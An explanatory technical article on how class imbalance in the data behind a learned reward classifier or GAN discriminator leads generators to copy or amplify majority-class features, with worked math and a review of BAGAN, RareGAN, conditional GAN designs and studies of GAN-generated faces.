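# How class imbalance in a learned reward classifier pushes generative models toward majority-class features

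## How a learned classifier rewards a generator, and where class frequencies enter

A generative model learns from examples to produce new images, video or text. Some generative models, or generators, also learn from a second model that scores their output, and training adjusts the generator to raise those scores. The scoring model is trained on examples too, and real datasets seldom contain equal numbers of each class. A photo archive might hold ninety-five photos of dogs for every five of otters. This is called class imbalance, with dogs as the majority class and otters as a minority class. A scoring model trained on this archive can favour dog-like features, and a generator trained on its scores may produce otters too seldom or produce them badly.

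If 5% of the training data are otters, the generator may copy that imbalance and produce 5% otters, or amplify it and produce 1% or none. Amplification is a failure, since a generative model is roughly meant to match its training data, and the rarity of otters alone doesn't explain it. Much of the explanation is simple arithmetic about ideal classifiers, which real ones only approximate.

### Discriminators and reward models

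*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the oldest widely used version of this arrangement, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as an image. A second network, the discriminator, takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The two networks train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real.

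Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, described the generator's training as "a strange kind of reinforcement learning" (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). He also pointed out that the generator's objective never refers to the training data directly. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, so if the discriminator has learned little about otters, the generator has no other way to learn about them.

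The other common scoring model is the reward model, which is used to tune language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the standard method, in which developers fit a model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, then tune the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. The prediction usually takes the Bradley-Terry form, where the probability that a person prefers text a to text b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward model is therefore also a classifier, with pairs of texts as its inputs.

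Roboticists use a third variant, in which a classifier separates successful outcomes from unsuccessful ones and its output becomes the robot's reward. The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Learning Rewards* report one experiment with 50 demonstrations in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time and training with a learned classifier as the reward succeeded 62%. The term "learned reward classifier" covers all of these variants because each learns from examples, and its output serves as a generator's reward.

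An important difference between the two is whether the classifier keeps training alongside the generator. A GAN's discriminator keeps training on whatever the generator currently produces, so its reward is co-trained. Developers usually fit a reward model once and leave it fixed while the generator trains against it, so its reward is frozen. They do this mostly because new human judgements are expensive. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a co-trained classifier, in this case to improve diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step.

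### The ideal GAN copies

Write p(x) for the probability of an item x in the training data and q(x) for its probability in the generator's output. The discriminator D adjusts itself to maximise, and the generator G to minimise, the quantity

V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_p is an average over real items and E_q an average over generated ones. The first term is large when D gives real items high scores, the second when D gives generated items low scores. (In practice the generator often maximises log D(x) on its own output instead, because the original form gives it almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator rejects everything easily.)

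For a fixed generator the best discriminator follows point by point. At each x, D must choose a number that maximises p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D), and elementary calculus puts the maximum at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The score is above one half where the generator makes too little of something and below one half where it makes too much. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this D* into V and obtained −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of p and q from their even mixture m, where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p(x)/m(x)) over items x from p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and it cannot exceed log 2, which is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

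So the generator's unique optimum is q = p, where D* equals one half everywhere. The generated images then have the same class shares as the training data. If 5% of the training images are otters, 5% of the ideal generator's images are otters. The objective itself does not amplify the imbalance.

The proof assumes that both networks can represent any distribution, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that p is the true data distribution rather than a finite sample. Real training violates all three assumptions. The effect on a rare class then depends on how strongly the objective penalizes the generator for departing from p.

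### The price of dropping a class

Suppose that the minority class has share w and that no minority item could pass for a majority one, so the classes are disjoint. A generator reproduces everything else perfectly but never makes a minority item. Then q is just the majority distribution, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence works out as

½ [(1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − w/2)) + w log 2 − log(1 − w/2)].

| Share of the dropped class | Jensen-Shannon divergence | As a fraction of the maximum, 0.693 |
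|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.216 | 31% |
| 5% | 0.0176 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.0035 | 0.5% |

For small w, the penalty is about 0.35 times w. By this measure, a generator that never produces a class making up 1% of the data is still 99.5% of the way to perfect. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* that a generator can be a small statistical distance from the data and still miss some modes, or clusters of similar items.

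Other training objectives penalize the loss of a class differently. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) splits the KL divergence between two mixtures of disjoint classes into a part that depends only on the class shares and a part that depends on how well the generator renders each class. The paper is about a model's old and new behaviours, but the same algebra holds for otters and dogs. If q is the generator's distribution and p is the data's, the penalty under KL(q‖p) for dropping a class of share w is log(1/(1 − w)), about 0.051 for a 5% class and 0.010 for a 1% class. Under KL(p‖q) the penalty is infinite, so the generator cannot lose a class completely at the optimum. Minimizing KL(p‖q) corresponds to maximum likelihood, the ordinary way of fitting a model directly to data.

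The same decomposition applies when a generator renders a class badly, as well as when it omits one. In KL(p‖q), the error within each class is weighted by the class's share of the data, so a poor rendering of a 1% class counts a hundredth as much as an equally poor rendering of everything. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves the same way when the generator's class shares match the data's. A generator can therefore lower its Jensen-Shannon divergence by dropping a class it renders very badly. Suppose it matches the data except on a 1% class, where its attempts resemble nothing in the data. Its divergence is 0.01 × 0.693, or 0.0069. If it stops attempting the class and makes more majority items instead, the divergence falls to 0.0035.

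### What turns copying into amplifying

That last calculation shows how limited capacity amplifies an imbalance. A generator that cannot represent everything must make errors somewhere, and errors on the rare class add the least to its loss. In his tutorial, however, Goodfellow doubted that limited capacity explains mode collapse in GANs, in which a generator loses variety until it covers only part of the data. He attributed mode collapse to the training procedure instead, noting that GANs often settle on fewer modes than their capacity would allow and do so under several different divergences.

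In the ideal game, the discriminator responds fully to every change in the generator. In actual training, the two take small steps in turn; Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step. If the generator changes too much while the discriminator stays fixed, it scores best by sending every random input to the single output that the current discriminator scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in their 2014 paper and called it "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's tutorial shows it in a toy problem with several clusters of data in a plane, where the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another each time the discriminator learned to reject the current one. This behaviour does not in itself favour common clusters, so collapse will run consistently toward the majority class only if something biases the discriminator's scores toward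 that class.

Finite data can cause part of the tilt. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the ideal discriminator from the "empirical" one, which trains on a finite set of real and generated items and only approximates the ideal. For a rare class, that approximation is based on few real examples. If otters make up 1% of the real images, 53% of the discriminator's updates will include no real otters when each batch has 64 real images. If the whole training set has only a dozen otters, a discriminator with enough capacity can memorise them and may then score an equally good new otter image as fake. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe a related failure on the generator's side, which they call "old-mode starvation", in which small batches happen to contain no samples of an old behaviour and training proceeds as if the behaviour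 did not exist.

The remaining cause is a frozen reward, which pushes the generator toward majority-class features even with unlimited data and capacity. This happens because the reward itself depends on the class share.

### The class share inside the log-odds

A classifier that separates positives (real images, successful outcomes, approved texts) from negatives gives each item x a probability D(x) of being positive. Its log-odds for x are log(D(x)/(1 − D(x))). By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log of the density of x among the positives, minus the log of its density among the negatives, plus a constant that depends on how many positives and negatives the classifier trained on. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) sets out this result for GANs and related models.

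Now let the positives consist of disjoint classes with shares w_1, w_2 and so on. An item in class k has density w_k p_k(x) among the positives, where p_k is the distribution within that class. So its log-odds are

log w_k + log p_k(x) − log p_neg(x) + constant.

The first term, log w_k, depends only on the class share, not on the quality of the item. With dogs at 95% and otters at 5%, it is larger for dogs by log 19, or 2.94. A dog image then gets log-odds 2.94 higher than an otter image that is equally typical of its class and equally common among the negatives.

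The same term is well known in ordinary classification, where a network names the class of an image. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that the log of each class's training share is part of the network's raw output for that class, and that engineers can subtract it afterwards to get the output a balanced training set would have produced. This works because they know the class shares and have one output per class. A discriminator has a single output, real or generated, that combines the effects of all the class shares. Resampling the positives changes w_k in the training data.

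The second term, log p_k(x), is low for each member of a widely varied class, even a large one, because the class spreads its probability thinly. A low score for a minority item may therefore reflect variety within the class rather than scarcity of examples, and we can't tell which from the total score. Real classifiers may also fall short of the ideal. Liu warns in *Reward Learning*, lecture notes on the Stanford course, that a high-capacity classifier can become overconfident about visual artefacts, which leaves spikes in the reward for a generator to exploit. Those spikes can outweigh a gap of 2.94 in either direction.

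### Co-trained and frozen rewards

In a GAN the negatives are the generator's current output, so p_neg = q. If the generator renders each class correctly but gives class k the share v_k, the log-odds for a sample of class k reduce to log(w_k/v_k), given equal numbers of positives and negatives. They are positive for classes the generator makes too rarely and negative for classes it makes too often.

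Suppose the classes are split 95/5 in the data and 50/50 in the generator's initial output. The table compares a discriminator frozen at the start with one retrained to its optimum as the generator changes.

| Generator's output, majority/minority | Co-trained log-odds, majority | Co-trained log-odds, minority | Frozen log-odds, majority | Frozen log-odds, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +0.64 | −2.30 | +0.64 | −2.30 |
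| 80/20 | +0.17 | −1.39 | +0.64 | −2.30 |
| 95/5 | 0 | 0 | +0.64 | −2.30 |
| 99/1 | −0.04 | +1.61 | +0.64 | −2.30 |

Both rewards initially push the generator toward the majority class, which is correct because the generator starts out making too few majority items. The co-trained reward's push shrinks to zero as the shares reach 95/5 and reverses if the generator overshoots. At 99/1, for example, a minority item gets a considerably higher reward than a majority one. Under the frozen reward, the gap stays at 2.94 because that reward doesn't depend on how many dogs the generator is already making.

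Even with this correction, a GAN that has lost a class completely may have trouble recovering it. At 100/0, the ideal co-trained discriminator would give an otter an infinite log-odds score, but the generator gets rewards only for what it produces, and it produces no otters.

The Stanford slides propose the same remedy for frozen classifiers, but for a different reason. An algorithm that trains against a fixed classifier will find inputs that the classifier never trained on and happens to score highly. The slides suggest adding the inputs the algorithm reaches to the negatives and retraining the classifier, and note that GANs work the same way. Using the generator's output as negatives therefore corrects both this exploitation and over-production. With a preference model, developers can collect new human comparisons of the generator's latest texts and refit the reward. This should correct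 errors in the reward, but it does not correct over-production, because a Bradley-Terry reward contains no −log q(x) term. If people prefer formal answers to casual ones, they will still prefer them in each pair however many formal answers the generator already writes, so the refitted reward will keep pushing the generator towards formal answers.

### How hard the generator pushes

Developers who tune against a frozen reward almost always add a brake. It is a penalty, with strength β, on the KL divergence between the tuned generator π and the original one π₀. The generator then maximises

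E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The solution has a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives log π(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β + constant, and hence

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

The tuned generator is the original one with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula back through control theory in the 2000s to statistical physics, and says that the literature on tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

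Suppose a generator starts with a 50/50 class split and renders both classes well. A developer trains an ideal classifier on data with a 95/5 split as positives and the generator's initial output as negatives, freezes it, and uses its log-odds as the reward. Within each class, the data and generator densities cancel as before, so the reward is log w_k plus a constant, where w_k is the share of class k in the data. This makes exp(r/β) proportional to w_k^(1/β), and because the classes started with equal shares, their tuned shares are also proportional to w_k^(1/β).

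With β = 1, the generator produces the classes in a 95/5 split, the same as in the data. A stronger penalty, β = 2, gives 81/19, which is less imbalanced than the data. Weaker penalties increase the imbalance. With β = 0.5 the shares are proportional to 0.95² and 0.05², or 99.7/0.3, and with β = 0.1 the minority class appears about once in six trillion outputs. Without a penalty, the generator produces only the majority class. It may also lose variety within that class, because any distribution over the top-scoring items earns the same expected reward, including one that repeats a single image. Korbak and colleagues point out that, for rewards in general, maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the best-scoring output or outputs, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

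These cases share the same classifier, data and starting generator, so whether the generator copies or amplifies the imbalance depends on β alone. β = 1 gives copying only because of how the example is set up. If the generator had started at 95/5 and the classifier's negatives had come from a separate, balanced source, β = 1 would have given 99.7/0.3, because the starting shares contribute one factor of w_k and the reward contributes another. The outcome also depends on the form of the reward. Some practitioners replace the log-odds with the classifier's probability D or its logarithm, and Liu lists both as options. In the example, D is 0.66 for a majority item and 0.09 for a minority one, so tuning at β = 1 gives shares of about 64/36 with D as the reward and 88/12 with log D. A β value from one project is therefore a poor guide to the outcome in another.

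Recent papers appear to disagree about how much protection the KL penalty gives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any KL penalty, the optimal generator gives every output a non-zero probability, provided the original generator did, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and concludes nearly the opposite, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a low penalty strength such as β = 0.001, effectively only one solution remains. Both papers are right about the mathematics, but the second reading is more useful for rare classes, because a probability of one in six trillion for an otter is non-zero yet too small to matter in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level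 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also observe that if two outputs have the same reward, tuning leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the original generator, at any β. So if a tuned generator makes few otters, the reward may score the classes equally and the imbalance may come from pretraining. Showing that the reward caused the imbalance requires comparing the output before and after tuning.

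All of this describes the optimum, which the generator may be unable to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid, and a generator that cannot represent the ideal distribution over valid outputs. When β is small, the best distribution this generator can represent can concentrate on very few valid outputs, even though the ideal one would keep the original generator's variety among them. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. If it is correct, limited capacity and a weak penalty worsen each other's effects, and the closed-form shares above are optimistic.

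### Three imbalances that share a name

The term "imbalanced data" is used for at least three situations that affect the reward differently. The one discussed so far is imbalance among the classes within the positives (the w_k), which gives some kinds of good output a higher reward than others.

Imbalance between positives and negatives is a separate matter. If a classifier trains on ten negatives for every positive, its log-odds drop by log 10, or 2.30, for every item. The gap between dogs and otters stays at 2.94, and the constant cancels when the KL-penalised optimum is normalised. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026), which uses a classifier to estimate a density ratio, avoids the constant by putting equal numbers of each label in every batch. The imbalance does more harm if the reward is D itself, since the same ten-to-one ratio shrinks the gap between the two classes from 0.56 to 0.15.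 The imbalance also makes training harder. A classifier that answers "negative" to everything is right ten times out of eleven, and Liu warns that classifiers trained on unbalanced batches can settle into this kind of answer, which is useless as a reward.

Balancing positives against negatives does not balance the classes within the positives. The Stanford slides state that with balanced batches a classifier will score successful outcomes at least 0.5, even after some successes have ended up among the negatives. That holds if the successes among the positives have the same mix of classes as those among the negatives. In the worked example, the batches are balanced and all the generator's otters are good, but the ideal classifier scores them at 0.09 because otters make up half of the negatives and a twentieth of the positives.

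The last imbalance is among the people who supply the labels. Suppose 80% of a panel prefer formal answers and 20% prefer casual ones. Even if the data contain equal numbers of each kind of answer, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the panel's choices gives formal answers an advantage of log 4. A generator that starts with a 50/50 split then moves to 80/20 with β = 1 and to 94/6 with β = 0.5. Conversely, if casual answers are rare in the comparisons but win half the time against formal ones, their reward in the ideal case is just as high, because the model fits how often a text wins, not how often it appears. In practice, the reward for a rare class is less accurate and can be too high or too low.

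Korbak and colleagues note that most studies of this kind recruited their labellers only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia. In two studies they cite, pairs of labellers agreed 68% and 72% of the time. When labellers disagree this often, the make-up of the panel can determine which style the reward model favours, and counting the examples in each class would not reveal this effect.

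## Handwritten digits with almost no zeros

MNIST contains 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, roughly 6,000 for each digit from zero to nine. In *BAGAN* (2018), Mariani, Scheidegger and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich deleted 97.5% of the zeros, leaving about 150, and trained several GANs on the remaining images. They wanted a generator that could produce extra images of a rare class, so that developers could balance a dataset before training an image classifier on it.

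An ordinary GAN works badly for this purpose. If it trains on all the digits, it is barely penalized for leaving out the zeros, and if it trains only on the 150 zeros, it has too few examples to learn from. Mariani and colleagues therefore used conditional GANs, whose generators take a requested class as input along with the random numbers. The share of zeros in the output then depends mainly on how often someone requests a zero. The generator can still fail by drawing something else when a zero is requested, or by drawing the same zero every time.

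### Looking real and matching the request

The leading conditional GAN at the time was ACGAN, or auxiliary classifier GAN, which Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. Its discriminator has two outputs. One is the usual D(x), the probability that image x is real. The other, C(y|x), is the probability that x belongs to class y. When training requests class y, the generator's reward in the form that Mariani and colleagues describe is

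log D(x) + log C(y|x),

so the generator does best with an image that looks real and clearly belongs to the requested class.

Mariani and colleagues argued that these two rewards conflict for a rare class. Even if the generator learns to draw perfect zeros, the discriminator minimises its errors by labelling all zeros as generated, because real zeros are so scarce that almost every zero it receives is generated.

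The ideal discriminator, p/(p + q), gives the size of the effect, assuming that training requests all ten digits equally often and that the generator draws each of them perfectly. BAGAN's training uses equal requests, but for the ACGAN in the comparison this is an assumption. Zeros make up about 0.27% of the real images and, under these assumptions, 10% of the generated ones, so a perfect zero scores 0.0027/(0.0027 + 0.10), or about 2.7%. The other digits each average 11.1% of the real images and 10% of the generated ones, so a perfect example scores about 53%.

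No generator can satisfy both the realness reward and the class reward. As in any GAN, the realness reward pushes the generator toward the class shares in the data, where only 0.27% of the digits are zeros. The class reward pushes it to produce a zero every time one is requested, which would make zeros 10% of its output.

Whether the conflict spoils the zeros depends on what else the generator could draw. The sum of the two logarithms is highest where the product of D and C is highest. A perfect zero earns at most 0.027 × 1. An image that looks as real as a common digit has a D of 0.53, so it beats the perfect zero as soon as the classifier gives it a 5% chance of being a zero. A sloppy six with a large loop might qualify. (Odena and colleagues used the original GAN form of the realness reward, −log(1 − D), which raises the threshold to about 49%.)

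A classifier that never confused digits would give a clear six no chance of being a zero, so the generator would gain nothing by drawing a six when asked for a zero. The argument therefore holds only if the classifier is flawed, and ACGAN's training tends to produce a flawed one. In the original design, the classifier also trains on generated images, using the requested class as the label. If every digit is requested equally often, 97% of the images labelled "zero" are generated. If the generator starts drawing sixes when asked for zeros, an ideal classifier trained on that mixture will give any six about a one-in-three chance of being a zero, far above the 5% threshold. A zero would by then receive a high realness score, but this doesn't correct the generator because it has stopped drawing zeros.

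### BAGAN's single output

BAGAN (balancing GAN) merges the discriminator's two outputs into one, which assigns a probability to each of the n classes and to an additional label, "fake". The discriminator learns to label real images with their class and all generated images as fake, and the generator's reward is the log-probability of the requested class. Mariani and colleagues claim that a single objective rules out conflicting rewards, so the generator is never rewarded for a realistic drawing of the wrong digit.

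That claim is too strong. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) derives the ideal form of this kind of output for AM-GAN, a similar design. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the ideal probability of class y is p(x, y)/(p(x) + q(x)). This is the product of the ideal discriminator, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and the ideal classifier trained on real images, p(x, y)/p(x). Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, BAGAN's single reward is the sum of ACGAN's two rewards, and it still includes the low realness score for zeros.

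Two less prominent features of BAGAN's training probably matter more. Generated images never carry a class label, so the generator's mistakes can't change what the discriminator classifies as a zero. Generated images also make up only 1/(n + 1) of each discriminator batch, or one image in eleven for MNIST. At that ratio, an ideal discriminator gives a perfect zero a 21% chance of being a real zero and a perfect common digit a 92% chance of being a real example of its class. The gap in log-odds is still 3.7, but a wrong drawing now needs at least a 23% chance of being a zero to get a higher reward than a perfect zero.

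The other half of BAGAN's method is to initialize the generator and discriminator from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The autoencoder trains first, on all the images without labels, so it can use what it learns about pen strokes from the common digits for zeros too. The decoder's weights then become the generator's initial weights, and the encoder's weights become the initial weights of the discriminator's early layers.

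Next, BAGAN encodes all the real images of each class and fits a normal distribution to their latent vectors. To generate a zero, the training program draws a latent vector from the zeros' distribution and passes it to the generator. Ordinary GAN training then begins, with these distributions held fixed. The generator therefore starts out able to draw rough versions of every class, which should prevent mode collapse.

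### How well it worked

Mariani and colleagues tested BAGAN against ACGAN and against a plain GAN trained only on the rare class. In MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Flowers (photographs of five kinds of flower), they removed between 40% and 97.5% of one class, then repeated the experiment with each of the other classes as the rare one. They didn't need to alter the fourth dataset, the GTSRB collection of traffic signs, because its 43 classes already range from 210 to 2,250 images.

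The team used a separate network, trained on the complete datasets, to check whether the generated images matched the requested class. BAGAN's images were generally the most recognisable and the plain GAN's the least. Recognition fell as the team removed more images, most clearly for ACGAN on MNIST. BAGAN's images also varied the most, although all three methods became more repetitive on CIFAR-10 and Flowers under strong imbalance. None of the methods seemed to be copying training images.

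The most telling failure was on traffic signs, where ACGAN generated the common signs well but collapsed to a single image for each of the rarest classes. In one case, it generated a speed limit sign instead of the requested warning sign. If training requested all 43 signs equally often, an ideal discriminator would score a perfect example of the rarest sign at 19% and of the most common at 71%. The conflict therefore predicts that the generator will substitute a different, realistic sign, which fits this case if that speed limit was one of the more common signs. However, this is one example from a figure, not a measured error rate.

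New classifiers trained on datasets rebalanced with BAGAN's images had the best accuracy on the rare class for GTSRB and usually for MNIST. But for CIFAR-10 and Flowers, flipping the existing photographs left to right worked better than any of the GANs. BAGAN differs from ACGAN in both its output and its starting point, so these comparisons can't show which change helped.

### BAGAN fails with ten zeros

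In *RareGAN*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran a harder version of the test. They were mainly interested in computer networks, where an engineer might want to generate the rare requests that overload a server. To find out whether a request does this, the engineer has to send it and measure the result, so they assumed that a model may ask for only a limited number of class labels. In their MNIST experiment, zeros made up 1% of the images, so a limit of 1,000 labels yields about ten labelled zeros.

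BAGAN collapsed and drew near-identical zeros, as did ACGAN. A plain GAN trained only on the labelled zeros reproduced them from memory.

This is compatible with the IBM result. Zeros made up 1% of the data, compared with 0.27% in the BAGAN paper, but BAGAN had only about ten of them to learn from instead of 150. According to its appendix, *RareGAN* (2022) also ran BAGAN with two classes, "zero" and "any other digit", and otherwise kept the original settings. When both classes are requested equally often, half of all generated images are zeros. If the batches are still put together as in the BAGAN paper, an ideal discriminator gives a perfect zero a score of about 4%, compared with 21% in the ten-digit version. The latent vectors are also a problem, because a covariance fitted to ten points allows variation in at most nine directions. The experiment therefore shows that BAGAN breaks down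 with very few examples, but in a less favourable set-up than the one it was designed for.

RareGAN, the team's own method, keeps ACGAN's two outputs but changes how training uses the data. The realness output trains on the whole dataset because it needs no class labels, while the classifier trains only on labelled images. The training program estimates the share of zeros from the labelled sample and requests zeros at that rate.

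RareGAN also selects which images to label. Training runs in stages. The first selection is random, and each later stage uses its share of the labeling budget on the images that the classifier classifies with the least confidence. These images are atypical, but Lin and colleagues prove that selecting them does not distort the ideal generator's zeros, provided that no image could belong to both classes. The proof relies on the realness output being trained on all the data.

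The last component, a weighted loss, multiplies each rare image's contribution by a factor w, normally 3, and slightly reduces the contribution of every other image. If zeros make up 1% of the data, the model trains as if they made up 3%. The weights apply to both real and generated zeros, so a perfect generated zero still scores one half, and this avoids the conflict that occurs in ACGAN with equal requests.

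RareGAN generated varied zeros and had the best combination of quality and variety across five runs. But on images, nearly all of the improvement came from the unlabelled data, and neither the choice of labels nor the weighting made much difference. This makes the remedy less impressive than it first appears, because a version of MNIST with 1% zeros contains about 550 of them, and RareGAN's realness output could train on them all while BAGAN had only ten. All the methods, including RareGAN, produced worse images as the share of zeros fell from 2% to 0.2%.

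Weighting did help with network traffic. Lin and colleagues looked for requests that make an internet name server send replies at least ten times their size, which attackers use to flood a victim. In a sample of 500,000 requests generated by RareGAN, 98% were distinct requests of this kind. A specialised search tool reached under 2%, even though it used 14.8 million labels and RareGAN used 200,000.

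### Requesting zeros only as often as they occur

The conflict in ACGAN comes from a mismatch between the shares of zeros in the real and generated images. If training requests each digit in its real proportion, p and q can be equal, and a perfect zero scores one half like everything else. In the ideal case, this removes the conflict. Users can still request any number of zeros after training.

That does not improve the zeros in practice. Lin and colleagues drew their ACGAN's requests in the real proportions, and its zeros were still poor and repetitive. Too few examples were enough to cause the failure without any conflict between the rewards.

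The generator gets little practice at making zeros. At 0.27%, only about one batch of 64 in six includes a request for a zero, and mistakes on zeros have almost no effect on the generator's loss. *Improved Balancing GAN* (Huang and Jafari, 2020) partly tests how much this matters, using microscope images of blood cells. The normal cells had 5,600 training images, while three stages of malaria infection had between 106 and 887 each. The paper uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike.

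| Model | Normal (5,600 images) | Ring (292) | Schizont (106) | Trophozoite (887) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAGAN | 198 | 214 | 279 | 185 |
| New conditional GAN, real proportions | 91 | 184 | 234 | 156 |
| The same with an autoencoder start, real proportions | 78 | 212 | 227 | 168 |
| The same with an autoencoder start, equal requests | 97 | 153 | 214 | 142 |
| Real training images, for comparison | 20 | 94 | 127 | 58 |

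Requesting all classes equally often, instead of in their real proportions, improved all three rare classes but made the normal cells worse. Huang and Jafari recommend equal requests to anyone who mainly wants the rare classes. But they also introduced a penalty for real images paired with the wrong label at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement. The rare-class scores are also rough because they come from comparisons with only 73, 27 and 222 real images.

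The table is also evidence against BAGAN's autoencoder, since adding one to the new model improved results for normal cells but worsened them for two of the three rare classes. Huang and Jafari attribute the original BAGAN's poor results to classes that look alike. The latent vectors of these classes overlap, so generating one kind of cell can start from a vector that also fits another.

### What later conditional GANs changed

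These were early results, and later work found a fault in ACGAN unrelated to rare classes. Odena and colleagues had already noticed that image quality fell as they added classes, and they divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, among 100 separate models. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traced a related loss of variety to the class reward itself.

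Gong and colleagues also ran an MNIST experiment in which half of all the images were zeros. Group A contained 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros, group B contained 5,000 twos and 5,000 zeros, and the generator was trained to draw digits from a requested group. As the weight on the class reward increased, ACGAN drew fewer zeros. This happened because a zero could come from either group, so the best classifier gives it a probability of one half, while a one certainly belongs to group A and earns the full reward. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) adds two simple cases in which ACGAN provably learns a biased distribution. Drawing too few zeros therefore does not by itself show that an ACGAN is suffering from class imbalance.

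Gong and colleagues' solution, TAC-GAN, adds a second classifier that trains only on generated images, and reduces the generator's reward when that classifier easily identifies the requested class. ADC-GAN, by Hou and colleagues, instead gives the classifier separate labels for real and generated zeros, so that its output reflects how the two differ. The projection discriminator, which Miyato and Koyama published in 2018, drops the separate classifier and scores the image and the requested label together. Showing the discriminator the label predates ACGAN. Mirza and Osindero did so shortly after the first GAN paper, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history.

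A joint score resolves the conflict over zeros, at least in the ideal case. When all digits are requested equally often, a perfect zero under the label "zero" still scores only 2.7%. But the part of the log-odds that depends on class shares is now the same for every image the generator might draw under that label, so it doesn't favor any of them, and changing zeros that are already right doesn't raise the score.

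Hou and colleagues compared these designs on CIFAR-10 by measuring FID within each class. ADC-GAN scored best at 40.5, followed by the projection discriminator at 48.9, TAC-GAN at 56.7, ACGAN at 57.7 and AM-GAN at 69.3. AM-GAN has the same kind of class-or-fake output as BAGAN, though in this test it also had an ordinary discriminator, so merging the outputs did not improve quality within classes here. On ImageNet with large batches, BigGAN, which uses a projection discriminator, did better than ADC-GAN, with an overall FID of 7.9 compared with 9.5 after the same number of training steps.

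CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so scores on it are weak evidence of how well any of these designs would work with only 150 zeros. Gong and colleagues' theory also assumes equally common classes. For unbalanced data, they suggest sampling rare classes more often so that all classes appear equally often in training, which means showing the same few rare images many times.

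## Faces of engineering professors: copying an imbalance or amplifying it

Unlike the conditional GANs in the digit experiments, an ordinary GAN can't be told which class to generate, so only its training can make its class shares match those in the data. Ideally, they would match. Two research groups tested whether they do for faces and reached opposite conclusions. One found that GANs trained on mostly white, mostly male faces generated female and non-white faces much less often than they appeared in the training data. The other found that a newer GAN reproduced the training shares almost exactly.

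### Fewer women and almost no non-white faces

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, collected 17,245 headshots from the faculty directories of leading US engineering schools and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained two main GANs on them: DCGAN, a simple early design that many practitioners used because ready-made code was available, and ProGAN, a later one with much better image quality. (The team had reported the same direction of change in *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), and a journal version, *Imperfect imaGANation* (2022), followed.)

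The team trained each GAN three times from different random starting points, with 50 passes through the data each time. They took 50 images from each run, which gave 150 generated faces per design to compare with 50 real ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then classified each face's features as mostly masculine, mostly feminine or neither, and its skin color as white, non-white or impossible to tell. Each worker saw images from only one source, plus two celebrity photos with obvious answers, which the team used to discard careless responses. This left 25 to 30 usable responses for each set, and the team labeled each face by majority vote.

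With DCGAN, the share of faces labelled feminine fell from 20% to 6.67%, and the share labelled non-white fell from 24% to 1.33%. With ProGAN, the non-white share fell to 11.33%, while the feminine share stayed much closer to 20%.

These percentages come from small counts. For DCGAN, 10 of the 50 real faces were feminine compared with 10 of the 150 generated ones, and 12 real faces were non-white compared with 2 generated ones. A one-tailed test for a difference between two proportions gives p-values of 0.0032 and 0.000000027, as the paper reports. For ProGAN's non-white faces, the paper reports 0.00105, but the same test on the counts (12 of 50 and 17 of 150) gives about 0.014, which is much weaker evidence. The test also assumes that all 150 generated images are independent, although they came from three training runs. If one run stops producing a class, all 50 of its images are affected.

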